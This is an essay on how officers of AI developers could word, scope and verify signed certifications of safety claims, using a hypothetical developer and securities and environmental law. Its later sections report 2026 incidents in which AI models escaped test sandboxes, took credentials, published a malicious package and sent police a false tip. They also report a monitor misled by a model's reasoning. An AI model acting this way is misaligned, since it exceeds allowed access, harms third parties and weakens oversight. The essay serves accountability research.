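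If Tarnbrook's engineers could count only to within 15 per cent, the true total could be above 10^26, and no officer should sign the original Claim A. Small errors can also add up, so an auditor would normally look for errors much smaller than one that would matter on its own.

### Claim B and its records

Claim B depends on which edition of the framework Tarnbrook means. A company could delete an awkward test from its framework a week before release and still truthfully claim to have run every evaluation the framework requires. "The released version" is also uncertain, since the testers may have evaluated a copy of the model from before a last round of fine-tuning.

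The words "as reported" can hide a more serious problem. Suppose Tarnbrook ran a test of biological weapons knowledge four times and published the lowest score. The published number would match a real record, but the selection would not be neutral. The IAASB guidance makes the same point about employee surveys, where neutral criteria may require a company to report the unfavourable answers along with the favourable ones. Tarnbrook should therefore report every run:

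> Before releasing Heron on 1 March 2027, Tarnbrook tested the released weights with all 14 evaluations listed in its safety framework of 10 January 2027. The annex gives the result of every completed run, including repeats, and describes every departure from the written test procedures.

An auditor can check this claim by comparing the framework, the test logs and the annex. The claim does not cover how well the 14 evaluations detect danger.

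A percentage is a poor measure of materiality here. If Tarnbrook ran 13 of the 14 evaluations, it complied with 93 per cent of its list, but the missing one might be the only test for biological weapons. The IAASB standard describes a similar case, in which an organisation complied with nine provisions of a law and broke a tenth, and leaves the practitioner to judge how important the tenth was. Tarnbrook could make that judgement easier by stating in advance that it will treat as material any missing evaluation and any error that moves a result across one of the framework's thresholds. Even a small misstatement is more likely to be material if it was deliberate, because it casts doubt on everything else the company has reported.

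### Claim C as an opinion

Neither "low" nor "catastrophe" has an agreed meaning. Tarnbrook could define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 50 people, and a low risk as less than one chance in 1,000 over the next year. Readers would then know what the claim meant, but they still could not check it, even by waiting out the year, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the true chance is one in 1,000 or one in 50.

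According to the IAASB guidance, an auditor can examine a company's greenhouse gas emissions because accepted definitions and methods exist. The company's effect on global temperature may not be a suitable subject, since it is hard to separate from everything else that warms the planet. Claim C has the same difficulty, because whether Heron contributes to a disaster will depend partly on attackers, other companies' models and how well the potential victims defend themselves.

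For forecasts, the guidance has the practitioner examine whether the company has a reasonable basis for its assumptions, and accepts that nobody can determine whether the forecast will come true. Claim C can therefore be certified only as an opinion that someone honestly holds, on grounds that they state:

> On 20 February 2027, five of the seven members of Tarnbrook's risk committee believed that Heron has less than one chance in 1,000 of contributing to an event that kills 50 or more people in the year after release. The annex gives their grounds, assumptions and main uncertainties, the evidence Tarnbrook knows of against their opinion, and the other two members' reasons for disagreeing. The factual statements in the annex are accurate.

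An auditor can check much of this against records. If an auditor finds an email in which three of the five put the chance at one in 50, the auditor can conclude that the claim is false without predicting anything. An auditor can also judge whether the grounds support the opinion, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. That judgement is harder, and two good auditors might disagree.

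Defining "low risk" as passing all 14 evaluations would let an auditor check Claim C, but the claim would then only repeat Claim B in more comforting words. Most readers would still take "low risk" in its ordinary sense, and under the IAASB standard a company's own criteria are unsuitable if the result misleads the intended readers.

### Claims of absence

Many readers of Claim A will want to know whether Tarnbrook has trained anything above the threshold. Heron's training records cannot show this, because evidence of an undisclosed run would be elsewhere. An officer who certifies that "no other run took place" has to account for all the company's computing capacity, which requires a complete inventory of the chips it owned or rented in the period. The recorded jobs can leave some capacity unaccounted for, as long as it is too little for a run of 10^26 operations. But the inventory could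 omit chips, such as those rented by a subsidiary, and comparing it with the recorded jobs would not reveal the omission.

Claim B also depends on certain things not having happened. An auditor can easily confirm that Tarnbrook skipped no required evaluation, because the framework lists only 14. To show that it left out no bad result, the company needs a log that automatically records every test run and that the testers cannot edit.

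Claim C is much worse in this respect, because it assumes that the committee has overlooked no important route to catastrophe. The IAASB guidance suggests checking a company's list of risks against its risk register and board minutes, if the company maintains both properly. This could show that the committee considered every danger that anyone at Tarnbrook had written down, but there is no record to check for dangers that no one has thought of.

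If a complete inventory is impossible, an officer can describe the search instead, for example: "We examined the job records of the four data centres listed below and found no other training run above 10^25 operations." This is weaker than a claim that no other run exists, but an auditor can repeat the search.

### A true claim that misleads

Suppose Tarnbrook had also trained a larger model, Osprey, with 3 × 10^26 operations, kept it for internal use, and used it to generate much of Heron's training text, a technique called distillation. Claim A and the certifiable version would both still be literally true. An auditor could trace every operation in Heron's count without finding an error.

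An insurer who read the certificate would probably conclude, wrongly, that Tarnbrook was not working on the largest models. Osprey alone would make the company a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. The insurer might also underestimate Heron, because a model that learns from a larger one can be more capable than its own training compute suggests. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means judging all of a company's work after examining only part of it.

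The claim fails the test of completeness, and a footnote might not fix it. In another example from the IAASB guidance, a company runs a water-saving programme at three sites, and consumption rises at one. The company asks for assurance on only the other two while it investigates. The IAASB considers it unlikely that this engagement would have a rational purpose, even if the company disclosed the exclusion, because readers want to know the programme's results, favourable or not. By the same reasoning, Tarnbrook should put Osprey in the claim itself: "Tarnbrook trained Heron with 9.0 × 10^25 operations, partly on text from Osprey, a model that it trained with 3 × 10^26."

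### Whether narrow claims leave out what matters

The public presumably cares most about Claim C, but the rewritten claims give it only an operation count, a list of tests and a committee's opinion. A critic could fairly object that the process keeps what auditors can check at the expense of what matters. Signatures on Claims A and B might even make Claim C look verified. The IAASB guidance addresses part of this danger by advising that it is generally inappropriate to select only the information that is easier to assure or that flatters the company.

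But the original Claim C was of little use, because almost any evidence would have been compatible with "a low risk" and nobody could have shown that Tarnbrook was wrong. A legislator who reads the certifiable version learns that two of the seven committee members disagreed, and why, and can call them to testify. Stating a claim's limits also shows outsiders what work remains. Climate scientists can use a company's emissions figure even though the company cannot certify how its emissions affect the weather, and outside researchers could use Tarnbrook's test results in much the same way.

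This defence of narrow claims works only if readers see the claims' limits. Tarnbrook could publish three careful statements in an annex and put "independently verified" at the top of its website, and most people would read only the website. Under the IAASB standard, a practitioner should consider before accepting the work whether the client intends to misuse the practitioner's name. An auditor who will examine only Claims A and B should insist, before starting, that Tarnbrook keep the auditor's name away from Claim C.

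## Wording the officer's certification

Tarnbrook's rewritten Claims A and B are definite enough for an officer to sign. The officer's risk in signing depends on the words introducing the claim, such as "based on my knowledge", and on which states of mind the law punishes. Under different wording or laws, an officer who signs the same false claim without checking it might commit perjury or tell the literal truth. US law has long used such certificates for company accounts and pollution, so a developer can borrow their wording.

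### The two Sarbanes-Oxley certificates

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign two certificates with each quarterly and annual report. Section 302 (title 15 of the U.S. Code, 2010) sets out the longer one. The officers certify that they have reviewed the report. They also certify, "based on the officer's knowledge", that it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, that it omits nothing needed to keep it from misleading, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Because these last three statements cover only what the officer knows, an officer unaware that a subsidiary invented its sales can truthfully sign them.

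The statements about internal controls have no such qualifier. The officers certify that they are responsible for the controls, designed them to bring material information to their own attention, and have recently evaluated them. They also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about every significant deficiency in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. Most of this concerns the officers' own conduct, so officers who did not know that a number was false still cannot plead ignorance if they never set up or evaluated controls that would normally catch it.

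Section 906 applies the knowledge qualifier only to the penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, officers must state without qualification that the report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so "willfully", the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. The section doesn't explain the difference. Knowingly certifying a false report already seems deliberate, so the higher tier may be meant for officers who also knew they were breaking the law. An officer who honestly believed a false report was accurate commits no offence under either tier.

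Section 304 of the Act is stricter on officers who did not know of the misconduct, but its penalties are only financial. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay their bonuses and their profits on company shares for the 12 months after the false accounts came out. The text does not require the misconduct to have been their own.

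### Certificates in pollution law

The federal rule on Clean Air Act permits, 40 CFR 70.5(d), requires a responsible official to certify that a document is true, accurate and complete "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". The Washington Administrative Code (1993) uses the same wording for that state's permits. The official is certifying both that they believe the document is true, accurate and complete and that they made a reasonable inquiry.

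The water-discharge certificate in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Signatories to permit applications and reports* is longer. The signer certifies that they directed or supervised the work, and that it followed a system designed to have qualified people gather and evaluate the information. Based on inquiry of the people who manage the system or who gathered the information, the signer certifies that the information is true "to the best of my knowledge and belief". The signer also acknowledges that knowing violations can lead to a fine or prison, which makes it hard to claim later that they didn't know the penalties.

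The water certificate names the people to ask, which makes it more definite than the air certificate but also easier to satisfy as a formality. An officer who asks the plant manager whether everything is in order, and is told yes, has asked the right person. Under the air certificate, asking only that might not be a reasonable inquiry if the figures looked odd. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification*, which covers risk plans for dangerous chemicals, combines the two formulas, so the signer's statement rests on "knowledge, information, and belief formed after reasonable inquiry".

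The water rule also limits who can sign a permit application. Plant managers can sign only if they have the authority to make management decisions, such as recommending major investments, and can ensure that the necessary information systems exist. By that standard, Tarnbrook's head of evaluations could not sign for Heron if she had no say over the budget for logging tests.

In 1986 a trade association of car makers asked the US Environmental Protection Agency to add "to the best of my knowledge and belief" to the manifest, the form that accompanies each load of hazardous waste. EPA (1986) refused, explaining that senior people who sign permit applications get a qualifier because they may lack first-hand knowledge of the contents, whereas the person who signs a manifest should have it. This rule is sensible for AI developers too. The engineer who loaded Heron's weights for a test can certify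 their fingerprint without a qualifier, but the chief technology officer, who was not there, would need one.

Two other certificates are closer to the claims that gave Tarnbrook the most trouble. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Monitoring* lets a semiconductor plant, if the regulator agrees, certify after inquiry that no dumping of toxic organic chemicals has occurred, instead of measuring the chemicals. This resembles a certificate that "no other run took place". Its obvious weakness is that the regulator gives up the measurement that might have exposed a false certificate.

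The other is a hazardous-waste certificate reproduced by FindLaw, in which the owner states that they believe the site complies with the rules and "will continue to comply" until the permit expires. The owner bases this belief on asking the people who conducted a compliance audit. An officer at Tarnbrook should be careful about copying that arrangement, because the auditor may have relied on the officer's own letter, in which case each would be relying on the other's word.

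### What each qualifier does

An officer who certifies a false claim about Heron can be penalized only if the certificate itself was false and the law punishes signers with the officer's state of mind. The qualifier affects whether the certificate was false, and the penalty clause may add its own requirement about state of mind, as section 906 does.

Actual knowledge means what the signer is aware of. A certificate "based on my knowledge" is true as long as the signer knows of no error, which makes signing safer for an officer who finds out less.

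Certifying a belief requires slightly more, because the signer must think the claim is true. An officer who has never considered the question has no belief to certify. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about opinions in a share prospectus, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if it leaves out important facts about how the speaker reached it. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

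"After reasonable inquiry" holds the signer to what a careful person in the same position would have found out. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge. Contracts for the sale of a company often define "knowledge" this way so that a seller cannot benefit from failing to look.

If a certification is worded in terms of what the officer knows, the doctrine of wilful blindness limits the officer's ability to claim ignorance. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech* (2011), courts treat a person as having known a fact if they believed there was a high probability that it existed and deliberately acted to avoid learning of it. Carelessness or recklessness is not enough.

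An unqualified certificate is false whenever the claim it certifies is false. The early drafts of SB 1047 would have gone furthest in this direction, because they combined such a certificate with California's broad definition of perjury.

### One false Claim B under five wordings

Suppose that Tarnbrook ran its biological weapons evaluation on a copy of Heron from before the last round of fine-tuning. Claim B is therefore false, because Tarnbrook did not test the released weights with all 14 evaluations. The chief technology officer signed for it and did not know. She might have come to sign in any of three ways:

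- She was careful. She questioned the head of evaluations and compared the fingerprints in the test log, but a software fault had recorded the wrong fingerprint.
- She asked nobody. She signed between two meetings and assumed that all was well.
- She avoided the answer. An engineer wrote to her that one fingerprint was probably wrong, and she told the team to send her no more details until after the launch.

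The table assumes a penalty for knowingly making a false statement in a certificate, except in the last row, where the penalty applies to any false certificate. It uses the plain meaning of each phrase, but a court might read some of them differently.

| Wording | She was careful | She asked nobody | She avoided the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Based on my knowledge" (section 302) | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
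| "Information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry" (air permits) | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| "Based on my inquiry" of those who manage the system (water discharge) | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| No qualifier, penalty for knowing falsehood (section 906) | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| No qualifier, penalty for any falsehood (strict liability) | Liable | Liable | Liable |

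If the certificate says that the officer made inquiries, an officer who asked nobody knows that statement is false when she signs, even though she doesn't know that the test used the wrong copy. Including that statement can therefore make carelessness punishable even under a law that punishes only knowing falsehoods, as the FRONTIER Act's ban does.

If an officer certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry but asked only one perfunctory question, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she knew the certification was false, because she could honestly, if wrongly, think that the question was enough. A certificate that lists what she did leaves less room for this defence. She might also be caught by the statements on controls required by Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which are not limited to what she knows, if she had never evaluated the system that recorded the tests.

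### What securities law covers at listed AI companies

Some AI developers are publicly listed, so their executives must already sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, joined them in June 2026 (KRCU, *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Its filing for the share sale included results to 30 September, so its first certified report will probably be the annual report for 2026, due in early 2027.

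OpenAI is still private, and its officers sign neither certificate. It announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, believes it will be ready to list in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

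The section 302 certificate covers the whole periodic report, including what it says about AI safety. Anthropic's registration statement indicates what such a report might say. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the statement's 335 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. An officer can sign such warnings with little risk, because almost no event could prove them false.

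A warning can still mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. A federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet on that ground in 2021. Anthropic avoids the problem by stating that its models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in misaligned ways (quoted in Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever*).

A registration statement doesn't need a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, but signing the statement is riskier than signing a certificate. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood in the statement, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it did not know. To avoid liability for the parts that no outside expert vouched for, the executives and directors who signed must prove that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe those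 parts were true, which is easier if they kept notes.

Regulations of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extend the section 302 statements to "disclosure controls", the procedures for getting required information to the people who prepare a company's reports. A serious finding by a safety team should therefore reach the signing officers, but only if it would matter to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is expected because securities law defines a material fact by its importance to a reasonable investor. A company could lawfully leave out a flaw that endangered other people without threatening revenue.

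The certificates also leave out most of the documents in which developers make their safety claims. They cover periodic reports to the SEC, but not system cards (the reports on a new model's tests that developers publish with it), safety frameworks, risk reports or executives' public messages. For example, no officer had to certify Dario Amodei's promise, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

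Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, applies even to false statements a company never filed, such as those in a system card, if investors would be likely to rely on them. But an investor who sues must show that the company lied or was reckless, and that the falsehood caused a loss on the shares. A user harmed by the model could not sue under the rule. If Tarnbrook were listed and put Claims A and B only in its launch announcement, nobody would have to certify them.

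*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a preprint posted in February 2026, proposes to fill this gap. It argues that AI developers are in much the same position as companies before the accounting scandals that led to the 2002 Act, because they report on themselves and outsiders cannot check their claims. It recommends personal certification, independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body. It would also require companies to disclose human-like design features and stop them from shifting blame to an AI system by treating it as a legal person.

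The comparison with accounting is reasonable on incentives but weaker on criteria. A finance chief who certifies that accounts are fairly presented can check them against detailed accounting rules. The preprint proposes that companies answer for whether a deployment is appropriate, a judgment that has no such rules and is much closer to Claim C than to Claim A.

### A certificate for Claims A and B

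The following certificate for Heron combines the most useful parts of the existing ones. Tarnbrook's chief technology officer would sign it on the day of release, beginning with her authority and her inquiry:

> I am the chief technology officer of Tarnbrook. The teams that trained and tested Heron report to me, and I have the power to delay its release. I have read Claims A and B and their annexes. Schedule 1 lists the people I questioned, the records I examined and the dates. I asked each person whether they knew of anything that could make either claim false or misleading. Schedule 1 also lists every doubt they raised and what I did about it.

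The statement about the officer's power to delay a release follows the water-discharge rule. An officer without that power has little reason to look for problems, since she could not act on what she found. This part has no qualifiers because she knows what she read and whom she asked. The schedule follows the final text of SB 1047, which would have required the officer to describe how she verified compliance. Her question is open-ended because a tester asked "Did you run all 14 evaluations?" could truthfully answer yes without mentioning that one used an old copy.

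> After this inquiry, which was reasonable for an officer in my position, I believe that Claims A and B are true in all material respects and omit no fact needed to keep them from being misleading. I know of no evidence against either claim except what Schedule 1 discloses.

She needs a qualifier here, for the reason EPA gave in 1986. She did not run the tests or count the operations herself. "Reasonable for an officer in my position" sets an outside standard, whereas "which I consider reasonable" would let her set her own. The words on omission would require her to mention Osprey, the larger model behind much of Heron's training text. Under the last sentence, an officer who has seen contrary evidence but persuaded herself to believe the claim anyway may keep her belief but must disclose the evidence.

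> I am responsible for the systems that record Tarnbrook's training jobs and test runs. I evaluated them on 15 February 2027, and Schedule 2 lists every significant weakness I found. I have given the independent auditor both schedules and disclosed every suspected falsification of these records that I know of, however minor.

This part adapts the control statements in section 302. Claims A and B depend on logs. An officer who has never asked whether engineers can edit those logs has little basis for believing them. Small falsifications matter because someone who altered a minor record could also have altered an important one. The auditor needs the schedules to decide where to look and should check them independently.

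> I do not certify Claim C, or that the 14 evaluations can detect every dangerous capability. If I learn that Claim A or B was false when I signed, I will tell the auditor at once and publish a correction within seven days. If either claim proves materially false, I will repay my bonus for the 12 months after signing, unless I can show that I made the inquiry described above.

The exclusion makes it harder for the company's marketing staff to present her signature as a promise of safety. The seven days match the time the FRONTIER Act would give a licensed verifier to report that an earlier finding no longer holds. Without a duty to correct, an officer who discovered the wrong copy a week after release could stay silent and still have signed honestly.

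The repayment clause is needed because no current US law requires this certificate or sets a specific penalty for signing a false one. "Under penalty of law" would sound severe but refer only to general fraud law. Tarnbrook could put the repayment in the officer's employment contract. The sum resembles the one in section 304, and the burden of proof follows section 11, so she has good reason to keep careful notes. A statute would be better, because only Tarnbrook could enforce the contract and it might choose not to.

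### Ignorant signers and strict liability

A critic might say that this certificate, like most now in use, lets an officer escape liability for a false claim if she believed it. She keeps her bonus, even though the public relied on the claim. Strict liability would remove that excuse and the need to argue about what she knew.

But strict liability would mostly deter competent people from taking the job. Suppose that a careful officer can reduce the chance of a false certificate to 5 per cent per model and no further, because some errors are too well hidden. After ten models, the chance that she has signed at least one false certificate is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Few competent people would accept a job with a 40 per cent chance of prison that they could not reduce. The company would have to appoint someone who understood the risk less well or had less to lose, and that person's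 certificates would probably be false more often.

This argument is much weaker when the penalty is only financial. A company can insure against a fine or pay for better logs, and section 304 has not stopped listed companies from finding chief executives. A sensible law could therefore make the developer strictly liable for a false claim and penalize an officer personally only if they lied or did not inquire.

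An officer who asks nobody breaches a duty of inquiry by failing to ask. The duty is harder to apply to an officer who asked a few questions, because nobody has established what a reasonable inquiry into an AI model involves. When Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward signal, for example, a court might decide that a careful officer would have noticed, or that no officer could have. Until the standard is clear, honest officers have reason to fear being judged in hindsight, and lazy ones can claim that a quick look was normal practice. Agreeing on a list of steps before anyone signs would help with both problems.

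## Making a reasonable inquiry before signing

Tarnbrook's chief technology officer did not run Heron's tests and has no time to repeat 14 evaluations before the release on 1 March, so, like any senior officer, she has to rely on other people. Whether her inquiry is reasonable depends on whom she relies on and how she checks what they tell her. Courts have little experience of AI models, but American judges have long had to decide whether people who signed share prospectuses and court papers had properly checked the contents.

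### What courts expect of a signer

In 1961 BarChris, a company that built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public with a registration statement that overstated its profits. It went bankrupt the next year. The bondholders sued the people who had signed the statement, along with the underwriters and the auditor. All of them relied on section 11's defence of reasonable investigation, usually called due diligence. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York found that none of them had fully proved that defence.

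The lawyer who drafted the statement asked BarChris's managers good questions but accepted their answers without reading the contracts and minutes that would have contradicted them. The court expected him to check what he could easily verify, though not to repeat the audit. The auditor's employee had a proper written list of steps for reviewing recent events, but he skipped some of them and "did nothing to verify" the managers' answers to his questions.

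Securities law lets a signer rely on an expert for the part of the statement that the expert vouches for, unless the signer has reasonable grounds to doubt it. BarChris's outside directors could therefore rely on the audited figures, but its treasurer could not, because he knew facts that cast doubt on them.

The WorldCom ruling of 2004 addressed when a signer should doubt audited accounts. Banks had underwritten about $17 billion of the telephone company's bonds, relying on audited accounts that hid billions of dollars of expenses. WorldCom had reported spending a noticeably smaller share of its revenue on other companies' networks than AT&T and Sprint did. Judge Denise Cote held that a jury could treat this difference as a red flag, which would have obliged the banks to investigate even though the auditor had approved the accounts. The banks settled before trial, so no jury decided the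 question.

A red flag might be Heron scoring well below Tarnbrook's previous, weaker model on the biological weapons test. There could be an innocent explanation, such as better safety training, but the officer would have to find out why the score was lower, even if an outside evaluator had approved the result.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a court filing to make an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". The committee that drafted the modern rule told judges to consider how much time the signer had, and not to use hindsight. The rule also lets a lawyer allege something that further investigation will probably support, if the filing identifies it as such. An officer could similarly separate what the company has established from what it is still investigating.

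Under Rule 26(g), which covers the exchange of evidence before trial, a lawyer who signs a disclosure certifies that it is complete and correct at the time. Document searches often miss some files, and the usual question is what the lawyers did when they found out. In a patent case between Qualcomm and Broadcom, Qualcomm's lawyers were preparing a witness when they found 21 emails that the company had not handed over. The emails mattered more as evidence that the search had failed than for their content, but the lawyers did not search further. After the trial, Qualcomm found more than 46,000 documents that it should have produced, and in 2008 the court ordered it to pay about $8.5 million.

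Under these cases, an officer can reasonably rely on a subordinate or expert who is competent, who examined the relevant records first-hand, and whose answer fits everything else the officer has seen. She cannot rely on someone who is only repeating what another person said. She also needs to do more than ask the head of a team whether a complaint about that team is justified.

### From the claim to the records

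The officer starts by dividing Claim B into facts that somebody at Tarnbrook could know. These include which evaluations the framework listed on 10 January, which weights the test machines loaded, which runs finished, and which weights Tarnbrook is about to release. For each fact, she writes down who knows it first-hand and which record would show it. If nobody can name a record of the weights the machines loaded, she has already found a weakness.

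She then asks each of these people for a sub-certification, a signed statement that she will rely on. Many listed companies collect them from divisional managers before the chief executive signs the accounts. The useful ones provide evidence by describing what the person did, for example "I loaded the file with this fingerprint at 09:40 on 12 February." A general statement such as "I am not aware of any inaccuracy in Claim B" adds little beyond making another person answerable if the claim is wrong.

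Someone outside the evaluation team should next examine a random sample of the underlying test records. If 5 per cent of the records were wrong, a sample of 59 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong record. Random samples are much less likely to catch rare events. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. The officer needs a targeted search to find a rare but serious fault, such as one for every test machine that contacted an outside address.

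The certifying officer should ask the engineer about exceptions and dissent in person, without the engineer's manager in the room. She can ask, "What would you check if you didn't believe this claim?", which people can answer without accusing anyone. She should also consider calling whoever left the team most recently.

The company's internal auditors can test whether the controls work. They could start a practice evaluation with the wrong weights to see whether the system detects the error, or try to delete a run from the log. They should report to the board rather than to the officer, because the officer is responsible for the systems they are testing. WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered its false accounts in 2002 after the company's finance chief had asked them to postpone their work.

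The officer must resolve every warning sign with evidence that does not come from the person under suspicion. If an engineer thinks one fingerprint is wrong, she should have it recalculated rather than rely on an assurance from the head of evaluations. If she cannot resolve a doubt by 1 March, she can delay the release or narrow the claim.

The officer keeps an inquiry file containing the map of facts and people, the sub-certifications, the sampled records, each doubt and its resolution, and a list of what she did not check and why. On the day she signs, she can send the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so the auditor can tell if anyone adds to it later.

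The officer needs a detailed file if she has to prove her own inquiry, as she would under section 11 of the Securities Act or the repayment clause in her certificate. But a prosecutor could use the same file as a list of every warning she saw, so some lawyers would advise her to write down less. That may be good advice for her personally if the law punishes only knowing falsehoods, which is another reason to dislike such laws.

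### Six signatures on one log

Suppose that the officer skips the map and simply collects six sub-certifications for Claim B:

| Sub-certifier | What they certify | What they looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Test engineer | The tests ran on the released weights | The fingerprint in the evaluation log |
| Engineering lead | The runs followed the written procedures | The engineer's summary of the log |
| Head of evaluations | All 14 evaluations finished | A dashboard that displays the log |
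| Framework manager | The 14 evaluations match the framework | The framework and the log |
| Release manager | Tarnbrook tested the model it will release | The release fingerprint and the log |
| Vice-president for safety | The annex gives every result | The annex, which software produces from the log |

Because of a fault, the logging software copies the fingerprint from the release paperwork instead of calculating it from the weights loaded on the test machine. As in the earlier example, Tarnbrook ran its biological weapons evaluation on an old copy of Heron. The log still shows the expected fingerprint, so the release manager finds a match. All six people sign honestly, but Claim B is false.

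The six signatories are all reading the same wrong line in the log, so they will almost certainly all miss the error. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of noticing it, the chance of all six missing it would be 0.2^6, or about 1 in 16,000. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the log has this fault, about a 2 per cent chance of a false claim remains whether one person signs or six.

The signatures have some value, because the framework manager also consulted the framework and would notice if the log showed only 13 of the evaluations. But the six signatures amount to one piece of evidence about which weights Tarnbrook tested. The officer would learn more from a record that doesn't derive from the log, such as the storage system's list of the files that each test machine opened. The scheduler that assigns jobs to machines could show completed runs that are missing from the log. She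 could also have someone repeat the most important evaluation on the released weights.

An outside reader can have the same problem. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that it was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Good reviewers can find weak arguments that way, but they can hardly discover facts the report omits. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

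### What Anthropic could have certified in 2026

Anthropic's public account of its models' break-ins changed several times in 2026, so it is a useful test of what claims an honest inquiry can support.

Anthropic ran some of its cybersecurity tests in environments built by a partner, Irregular, and told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and that neither company knew. If an officer had asked whether the environments were cut off from the internet, both companies would presumably have said yes in good faith. Trying to open an outside web page from a test machine would have been a much better inquiry.

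On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. This was a red flag for Anthropic, which began to review its own tests two days later. It found three incidents within a day and disclosed them on 30 July. In the incident Anthropic considered the worst at the time, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation.

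Both the count and the explanation were wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the July search covered only transcripts in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet, and that it missed a set that also had access. A mistaken belief about internet access had also caused the incidents themselves. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, whereas the July post had dated the earliest incidents to April.

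Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation. The company had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, in effect accepting the account of the party under investigation, as BarChris's lawyer did. It now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 transcript from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

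The September search was much wider. It first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is good evidence, but finding four known cases is a weak test, because a search that caught only 70 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

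An officer should also ask how easily the reviewing model could be misled. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, also a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. It flagged about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the written reasoning, which had led it to treat the situation as unreal. The September search may not have had this weakness, but an officer could check by planting known cases with persuasive reasoning among the transcripts.

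In *Safe, as They See It*, a commentary dated 27 October, Brinsa (2026) uses the revised account to ask who should decide what the evidence shows. The revision dates from 9 September, and in October Anthropic added further cases and an analysis of a different incident.

Anthropic disclosed the further cases on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four less severe kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and covers only cases "identified to date". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model sent it on 18 July, before either of the earlier disclosures, but Anthropic found it only on 28 September and told the police on 7 October,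 according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The September statement may still have been true, because it ruled out only other cases of similar or worse severity.

The analysis of 23 October concerned tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Both organisations replayed the worst transcript. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's newer models started the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of replays, compared with 83 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubted that recognising a test explained the newer models' better behaviour, while AISI thought this was unclear.

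The table gives wording that a careful officer could have signed at each date, with the wording that would have gone too far.

| Date | Supported by the inquiry | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Before 23 July | "We understand that the test environments are sealed, but we have not tested this." | "The models have no internet access during tests." |
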